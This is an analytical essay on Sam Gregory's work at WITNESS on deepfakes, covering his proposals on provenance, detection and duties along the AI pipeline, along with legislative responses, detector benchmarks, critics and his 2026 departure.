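His main condition is that the recipe should be about "the how of AI-human media making, not the who". A citizen journalist in a repressive country, or a satirist mocking a president, should be able to use a camera or ChatGPT without giving a name. He told the Senate that provenance should protect privacy, let people opt in or out depending on the type of media, and avoid designs that authoritarian governments could easily turn against people. A law might require disclosure for AI content in certain cases, but provenance should always be optional for everything else.

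Separating how an image was made from who made it works well for synthetic images, because viewers can know that a picture of a bombing is synthetic without knowing who typed the prompt. It is harder with footage of a real bombing, where the useful facts are the time and place of filming. Gregory's answer is to let the person who filmed choose what to include and redact the rest, much the same choice he described in 2015.

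Two of Gregory's views are also in tension. He wants disclosure to be compulsory for some AI content and optional for everything else, which requires lawmakers to draw a line between the two, but he expects that line to become less clear. Suppose a woman films a police beating and uses an AI tool to blur the victims' faces. A careless law could treat her video as AI content and make her attach a provenance record to it. Gregory asked Congress to keep personal data out of all such records by default, which would limit the damage, but her video might still have to carry a mark that her opponents could use to call it fake.

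Gregory saw the danger of such marks. He warned the Senate about an "implied truth" effect, in which viewers trust a state broadcaster because its files have good records. He also warned of an "implied falsehood" effect, in which they distrust a citizen journalist because her files have no records. He wants media literacy to counter both. It may help viewers judge the broadcaster, whose signed footage can still be propaganda, but it is a less convincing remedy for the citizen journalist, who would still face the ratchet effect that *Ticks* described.

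### The pipeline of responsibility

Gregory's third proposal, meant to support the other two, is to assign duties to the makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on), open-source projects, app developers and platforms. When someone generates a picture in a phone app and posts it online, the company that built the underlying AI model can add a watermark, but the app has to preserve it, and the platform has to look for it and show the result to viewers. If any of them fails, viewers aren't told that the picture is AI-generated. Gregory says he is motivated by some fifteen years of fighting a "rearguard action" against the failures of social media.

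In the talk, he asked governments to ensure transparency, accountability and liability along the pipeline. Transparency is the best developed of the three. In his Senate testimony, he called for documentation of foundation models, testing before release, outside audits, and human rights impact assessments before and after release. Accountability means roughly that each company answers for its own stage.

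Gregory mentions liability but says little more about it, and neither of his written testimonies proposes a rule for who should pay when a deepfake harms someone. If platforms were liable for every deepfake they hosted, they would have a strong reason to delete anything doubtful, including genuine footage of abuses. If only the person who made the fake were liable, victims would often have nobody to sue, because that person is anonymous or abroad. A rule for model developers would have to deal with people who modify a model after its release.

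Open-source models are the hardest part of the pipeline to govern, and Gregory had mixed feelings about them, according to Senate Commerce Committee records. He valued them because outsiders can examine them for bias and adapt them to neglected languages and places. But people can also adapt them to produce sexual images of real people or of children. He suggested building in watermarks earlier, in the training data or the model itself, and legally requiring open-source developers to keep them. But he also testified that small developers may be unable to build reliable watermarks, and that rules only large companies can meet would strengthen those companies.

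Gregory was more definite about platforms. He said they should tell users about AI content, but that it would be unrealistic to leave the job to them alone because they can't reliably detect such content at scale after the fact. When a platform checks a very large number of posts, even a low false-alarm rate means that many real ones are wrongly flagged as AI.

Others at the Senate hearing wanted a different division of duties. Rob Strayer, who represented a technology industry group, argued for rules based on the risk of each use of AI, and for checking what existing law covered before adding more. Gregory objected that risk is hard to define in advance and that companies would end up defining much of it themselves, and he wanted lawmakers to start from people's rights. Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University went further than Gregory on labels, saying Congress should require both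 closed and open-source models to watermark images and video and supply a tool to detect the mark. Gregory advised against a blanket requirement to disclose AI in audiovisual media, although he told senators that people have a right to know when they are viewing substantially AI-made content they wouldn't expect. His approach leaves more room for satire and ordinary editing but would be harder to enforce than Krishnan's.

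### What he asked Congress to do

Gregory appeared before the Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023 and the House subcommittee on 8 November. His Senate testimony has five main requests:

- consult the communities that AI affects most before designing solutions
- support standard ways to disclose AI content, with optional provenance for other media
- ban the default inclusion of personal data in provenance records
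- pass a comprehensive privacy law, and let people keep their data out of AI training
- fund detection research and make the resulting tools accessible in the US and abroad

Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows that when senators pressed him on where to begin, he named election content as a good first place for visible labels and metadata, provided the law protects satire. He also suggested fellowships and other programmes to bring forensic skills to local journalists, who often could not prove that real content was real. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked who should be in charge, he praised the Federal Trade Commission's work for consumers but said he was probably not the best person to answer. The lack of a named enforcer is a significant gap because his proposal depends on many companies each doing their part.

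Gregory's most important addition in his House testimony was to ask for a federal law on sexual deepfakes made without consent. He cited an estimate that people would make more deepfake sexual videos in 2023 than in all earlier years combined, and reports of schoolgirls being targeted in the US, Spain and Brazil. He had opened the TED talk with the same harm, but detection and provenance do little about it. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her is not much better off if everyone knows it is fake. She needs people to stop making and sharing it, and a targeted law is a more direct way to achieve that than any label.

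### Advice for people who film

Laws and standards take years, and frontline witnesses have to film in the meantime. In *Fortify the Truth* (*Journal of Human Rights Practice*), Gregory (2023) discusses what they and their supporters can do. He says guidance needs to change for each stage of working with video, from filming through storytelling, analysis and sharing to preservation. Advice on filming, for instance, now has to cover deepfakes and when to use authenticity infrastructure. He describes some of these steps as speculation, which is reasonable because many of the tools were new.

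The article adds a threat that the TED talk hardly touches, which Gregory calls "floods of falsehood". Fact-checkers can examine one fake video, but a government could release hundreds of slightly different ones and bury the genuine footage among them. Detection tools would help only if they were fast and rarely wrong. Gregory emphasizes preserving real footage and letting communities control the archives. Investigators can compare the fakes with an intact original, but it has to be stored where the police can't seize it.

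He also sees both benefit and harm in the growing habit of examining every video forensically. Open-source investigators can strengthen a witness's evidence by working together to confirm where and when she filmed an abuse. But the same habit can subject her to endless suspicion from strangers, like those who spent days looking for a green screen behind the exercise instructor in Myanmar.

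## From 2024 to 2026: how the proposals fared, what critics say and Gregory's departure

### Sora and a change of tone

OpenAI put its first video generator, Sora, on sale in December 2024, and Gregory's response was fairly calm. In *OpenAI's Sora Is Here. There Is Still Time To Prepare*, Gregory (2024) wrote that Sora was too poor at human movement to make believable protest footage, though he expected it to improve. He was more concerned about context, because a user could give Sora a still image and have it generate what supposedly happened next, so a false event could begin with a real photograph. He also warned that people see shaky handheld footage as a sign of honesty. A filter that looks for violent or sexual content won't catch a clip that deceives through its style. WITNESS had told OpenAI about this problem, although OpenAI had not invited it to test the product before release.

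He kept roughly this tone through the first half of 2025. According to the Human Rights Defenders blog's *Witness' Sam Gregory gave Gruber Lecture on artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025), he said in a lecture at Yale that March that AI "acts as a powerful conduit for plausible deniability". He also described training people to film in ways that AI finds hard to copy. That advice may become outdated as quickly as the tips for spotting fakes that he had warned against. For the re:publica conference, he used his title to ask whether deepfakes were a "real danger or overblown hype", according to re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Sam Gregory* (2025).

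In July he told the AI for Good summit that political deepfakes were increasing but had not destabilised elections. He said the most widespread harm was still sexual images of women made without their consent. According to Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025), he expected that 99% of the time, viewers would learn from provenance that they needn't care about the AI in what they were watching, because it was entertainment or everyday chat.

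OpenAI then released Sora 2 with a social app for sharing the videos. In *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*, Gregory wrote that visual evidence was about to become unreliable and that tech companies had not yet committed to the safeguards. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, he objected less to the model than to the app, which presented faking an event as a joke and copying someone's face as fine until that person complained. He did not oppose all AI video, and some of his own staff were considering using it to depict abuse that no camera could reach.

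He kept his three proposals from 2023 and added two demands. He wanted stronger protection for people's likenesses, with consent for commercial use, an exception for satire, and tools that alert people when someone uses their face online. He also wanted companies to stop AI content from crowding authentic material out of people's feeds.

The rhetoric had changed more than the policy. The warning that "the clock on visual truth is ticking" is hard to reconcile with WITNESS's old advice to "de-escalate rhetoric". Convincing fakes had become common enough to justify more alarm, but even justified alarm can presumably help people deny real footage.

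In early 2026, bystanders' videos from Minneapolis contradicted official accounts of violence by federal immigration agents and forced a political response. Gregory told the New York Times that this was "an affirmation that we can still show what's real with video", a comment quoted in WITNESS's *It's getting harder but not impossible to film, verify and preserve* (2026). He was also worried, because after agents killed a resident, Alex Pretti, someone used AI to make an image from the real footage look sharper and more dramatic, and people then used the altered image to discredit the authentic evidence.

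### Detection after 2023

A detection tool could correctly flag the Minneapolis image as altered with AI and so help people deny a killing that really happened. Viewers needed the original footage and an account of how someone had altered it.

Gregory told the Geneva audience about three audio cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. In the first, a politician called a voter gullible. In the second, a military leader on a walkie-talkie called for bombing civilians, and the experts could not tell whether the recording was genuine. In the third, a politician claimed that recordings were AI when they were "in fact real". In Digital Watch's transcript, Gregory describes the gullible-voter recording as real too, but he then sums up the three as one fake, one undecidable and one real, so the transcript probably contains an error. The third case sounds like the one from Tamil Nadu. If it is,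 Gregory left out the qualifier "at least partly", which he had used in his TED talk, and did not mention that the experts had disagreed about the noisy clip.

In his Sora 2 essay, Gregory reported that people had falsely dismissed real content as AI in a third of the Force's recent cases. Some human rights groups had begun asking WITNESS to confirm that footage of atrocities was real before anyone had challenged it. In 2023 he had called false dismissals the most common kind of incident. At a third, they could still be the largest category, but most of the recent cases were something else. As in 2023, the Force's casework can't show how common false dismissals are elsewhere.

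WITNESS also drew on the Force's cases for TRIED, a benchmark it published in 2025 for judging detection tools by how they work in practice. Its criteria include coping with poor-quality files and giving results that a journalist can interpret. WITNESS found that some of the most advanced tools failed to give reliable results in 36% of the cases it analysed, for reasons including heavy compression and a lack of representative training data. That figure combines cases the tools could not solve with cases where their answers were unreliable. Unreliable answers are worse for a newsroom, because an editor who gets no answer knows to keep checking.

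Independent tests support Gregory's complaint about unequal access. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on AI images designed to look like credible news or documents. Hive's commercial detector caught about 75% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 1% of the real images. An open-source detector, AI-vs-Real, caught about 79% of the fakes but also flagged 69% of the real images.

If a newsroom checked 1,000 images and 50 were fake, Hive's tool would flag about 38 fakes and 9 real images, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be right. The open-source tool would flag 39 fakes and 656 real images. A newsroom that can afford only the open-source tool would be better off not using it, because only about one warning in eighteen would be right.

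Money doesn't solve the hardest cases, though. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three people reviewed each of 16,038 AI-generated videos without knowing their source, and all three labelled 1,080 of them real. Two more people then reviewed those, and 633 videos fooled all five. The researchers paired each of the 633 with a matching real video and ran detectors from three families on the pairs. The detectors did little better than chance at ranking the fake above the real one, and they caught few fakes with false alarms limited to 5%.

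These were the most convincing 4% of the videos, so the result is weak evidence about the average fake. For 93% of the videos, at least one of the first three reviewers did not answer "real". Human judgement was therefore more useful than Gregory's talk implied, although three people looking for fakes are a much better safeguard than one person scrolling through a feed. Still, a journalist would most want a tool for the convincing 4%.

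Gregory had come to expect less of detection. In 2025 he called it "essential but insufficient", because it took too much labour to use on more than selected, high-profile cases. WITNESS has since tried to spread that labour. Its *Reality Check* (2026) reports that WITNESS launched its first regional Force in September 2026, bringing together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts before the country's October election. This should help with local languages and context, but the experts still need effective tools.

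### Provenance and the filmmaker's name

Many companies use C2PA, and Tech Policy Press lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok among them. But few images carry C2PA data. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, checks for it in images collected from the web. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) shows that 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had it.

The count doesn't show why the other images had no record. Perhaps nobody attached one, or a website removed it. Gregory wrote that the C2PA data in Sora's videos was hard for viewers to access and usually disappeared when a video moved between platforms, and that users could easily remove the watermarks. If he is right, the chain he proposed in 2023 was breaking at the platforms.

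A label may not help even when it stays on a video. The Force dealt with a video in which an invented protester confessed to violence, and people who shared it believed it despite its AI labels.

So few images carry a provenance record that the ratchet effect *Ticks* predicted has had little chance to develop yet. At that level of adoption, provenance doesn't help viewers much either.

The danger to people who film has developed faster. WITNESS examined it in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report published while Gregory was still director. Masnick (2026) quotes the report's central example, an imagined documentary filmmaker, in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*.

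She uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors abroad require it. She entered her name, email address and country when prompted during installation. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, through a C2PA extension that handles identity. She could switch this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it. Near the end of production, she happens to film managers confronting workers who are trying to organise. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group in another country, but the file contains her name.

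In this story, nobody hacks anything and the filmmaker hasn't used AI. C2PA doesn't require her name, as Gregory had argued it shouldn't. But the software's maker turned on the option to include it, and the distributors made provenance a condition of doing business with them. Making her name optional protects her only if these companies leave the choice to her. She also can't redact information that she doesn't know is there, which is a problem for Gregory's view that the person filming should decide what to include.

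Software makers could fix this case by leaving identity off by default. Other risks in the report are harder to remove. Someone could collect an activist photographer's published files over several months and map her movements from the times, places and device numbers, even if no single file revealed them. Checking a file's provenance can also leave a record of who checked it. And a government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to the C2PA specification.

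Like WITNESS, Kaye and Dixon (2025) looked at this in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review they had published for the World Privacy Forum the previous September.

### Responsibility in law

The European Union has come closest to putting Gregory's pipeline of responsibility into law. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or viewing realistic synthetic media. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, these transparency rules take effect at the beginning of August 2026. The European Commission convened experts to write a code of practice on how companies should comply, and WITNESS joined the working group.

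WITNESS's *News and Events* (2026) reports that the code's drafters considered companies that provide generative AI separately from those that use it. Providers have to make AI output identifiable, and companies that use the technology have to label deepfakes. This is close to the division of duties Gregory described in 2023. In his Sora 2 essay, he had welcomed Article 50 and AB 853, a Californian law on disclosing AI content, as a chance to bring in tools that protect privacy. WITNESS considered the EU's rules progress but said they left key gaps.

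Combining these rules with C2PA creates a risk. WITNESS warned in its privacy report that a well-meaning regulator could require C2PA credentials without understanding which identity features this would activate. Gregory and his colleagues' own advocacy could contribute to such a requirement, because they had spent years asking governments to support provenance.

Masnick (2026) is harsher in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, arguing that the law targets a threat that "never really materialized" and burdens people who use AI properly. Anthropic, for example, began watermarking its models' text to comply, and Masnick worries about non-native English speakers and disabled people who use such tools to write. His claim about the threat is too sweeping, given sexual deepfakes. But Gregory shares his objection to a label that reveals only that someone used "some AI".

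That objection applied better to India's proposal. In November 2025 WITNESS's *News and Events* reported its response to India's draft rules on "synthetically generated information". WITNESS thought the rules were too broad, relied too heavily on platforms and could lead to the removal of satire, art and journalism. Gregory said that "we cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries". WITNESS proposed a separate law based on risk, which is a little surprising because Gregory had objected to that approach at the 2023 Senate hearing.

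### Is technology the right place to look?

Several critics think the whole debate gives too much weight to technology. Wilde (2025) argues in *Pyrite or Panic? Deepfakes, Knowledge, and the Institutional Backstop*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the improvements worth making are institutional, not digital. In the podcast *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) place this argument in the context of the long history of audiovisual fakery and what did or didn't happen with deepfakes in the 2024 elections. Wilde's argument is about the general response to deepfakes, not Gregory in particular.

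It is still relevant to Gregory. In the podcast interview, he borrowed the philosopher Regina Rini's idea of recordings as an "epistemic backstop", meaning that people who disagree about an event can settle the matter by checking the recording. Wilde looks to institutions for that backstop. Tech Policy Press' *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues more bluntly that a certificate of authenticity is worthless to people who distrust its issuer.

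Gregory's favourite historical example supports the critics. He told Computer Says Maybe that the officers' lawyers in the Rodney King trial dissected the video shot by shot. The jury acquitted three of the four officers and failed to agree on one charge against the other. George Holliday's tape was genuine, and a perfect provenance record would not have changed the outcome. Gregory drew much the same lesson, that a video needs an audience ready to see it and some way to turn it into accountability.

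In his defense, frontline witnesses often film the institutions that are supposed to establish the truth. In Myanmar the military controlled the television channel that showed the confession, and in Minneapolis the false accounts came from officials. People in that position can't wait for better institutions, and a verifiable video may be one of the few ways to put pressure on the ones they have. That is a good reason to keep building the tools, though it doesn't mean they will work where no court or newspaper will act on the result.

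Enli (2026) argues in *Authenticity in the Age of AI* that the focus on deepfakes as a threat to democracy is alarmist. In her view, AI has a larger effect through the accumulation of ordinary material such as automated posts, synthetic comments, chatbots that argue about politics, and "AI slop", which is cheaply made content in huge quantities. She is writing about political communication in general.

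Gregory had conceded part of this before she published. He said in 2025 that deepfakes had not destabilised elections, and he asked companies not to flood people's feeds. But his main proposals are a poor fit for the problem she describes, because knowing how one video was made does little against ten thousand fake commenters who never post one. Her criticism is weaker for human rights evidence, where a single clip may be the only proof that soldiers shot someone and one successful denial can end the case. It applies best to statements like Gregory's about the ticking clock, which generalise from that kind of evidence to society's entire sense of reality.

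*Authenticity controversies* (2026), an article in *Media, Culture & Society*, comes closer to Gregory's own field. It is about how AI-generated content changes struggles over authenticity when people use media to testify to oppression. It starts from the traditional view of such witnessing as relational, something that happens between people. On that view, provenance deals with only part of the problem. A signature can show that nobody has altered a file, but a viewer who distrusts the person who filmed it, or the group she belongs to, can accept that and still not believe her.

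### The award, the departure and the successor

In 2024 WITNESS won the first Peabody Award for Global Impact, which recognised its long use of new media technology in defence of human rights. Gregory deserves a share of the credit because he had led the programmes for much longer than he had been executive director. But he had been executive director for only part of the history the award recognised, so it isn't evidence about how well he ran the organisation. WITNESS's revenue for the year to June 2023 isn't evidence of that either, since he took over only a few months before that year ended.

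The work on AI is better evidence. Under his leadership the Force grew from a pilot into a regular service, and WITNESS used what it learned from the cases to develop TRIED. It also published a critical study of provenance technology he had helped to develop, a step many organisations would have found uncomfortable. His colleagues did much of this work, as they had before 2023. In December 2025, for instance, Mahsa Alimardani spoke for WITNESS when it asked Meta's Oversight Board to address a fake AI video of destruction in Haifa.

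In July 2026 WITNESS announced, without giving a reason, that Gregory would step down on 28 August. Gregory said he was proud of what they had built and would support WITNESS "from a different vantage point". The board had no successor ready and said it would search externally for an interim director, who would focus on continuity while it looked for a permanent one.

In October WITNESS (2026) named Polly Fields interim executive director. She had served on the board for seven years and, as co-chair, signed the announcement of Gregory's appointment in 2023. The search for a permanent director continues.

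### A "right to reality"

WITNESS has kept developing the argument without him. On 25 November 2026, two of its staff, Jacobo Castellanos and Bruna Martins dos Santos, published *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, an essay on whether human rights law needs an addition. Castellanos and Santos (2026) argue that existing rights mostly protect individuals, while the loss of a shared ability to establish what happened is a collective harm, often with no single victim or culprit.

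They suggest five protections. People should be able to know how content was made, and should not have their authentic evidence dismissed as fake. People should be protected from impersonation and from large-scale deception, such as AI content that simulates public agreement. They should also have a say in how systems for establishing authenticity work.

Castellanos and Santos share much of Gregory's position. They want information about how content was made but not about who made it, and they oppose a new burden of proof for those least able to meet it. Their legal approach differs from his. In 2018 Gregory started from existing rights and asked what they implied for deepfakes, and he later asked for specific duties along the pipeline. Castellanos and Santos ask whether existing rights are enough, and leave open whether the answer is a new right, guidance on the old ones or just a way of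 reading them together. They also address fake public agreement, which is closer to Enli's concern than most of Gregory's proposals are.

The right "to be believed" is the hardest of the five to make work. It covers authentic testimony and evidence, but the dispute is usually about whether the evidence is authentic, and a court must settle that before it can apply the right. Castellanos and Santos partly avoid this problem by asking states and companies to take reasonable steps, such as transparency and due diligence, rather than guarantee results. They also insist that no government or company should gain the power to define what is real. WITNESS now plans to study where existing human rights law falls short before it proposes a remedy.
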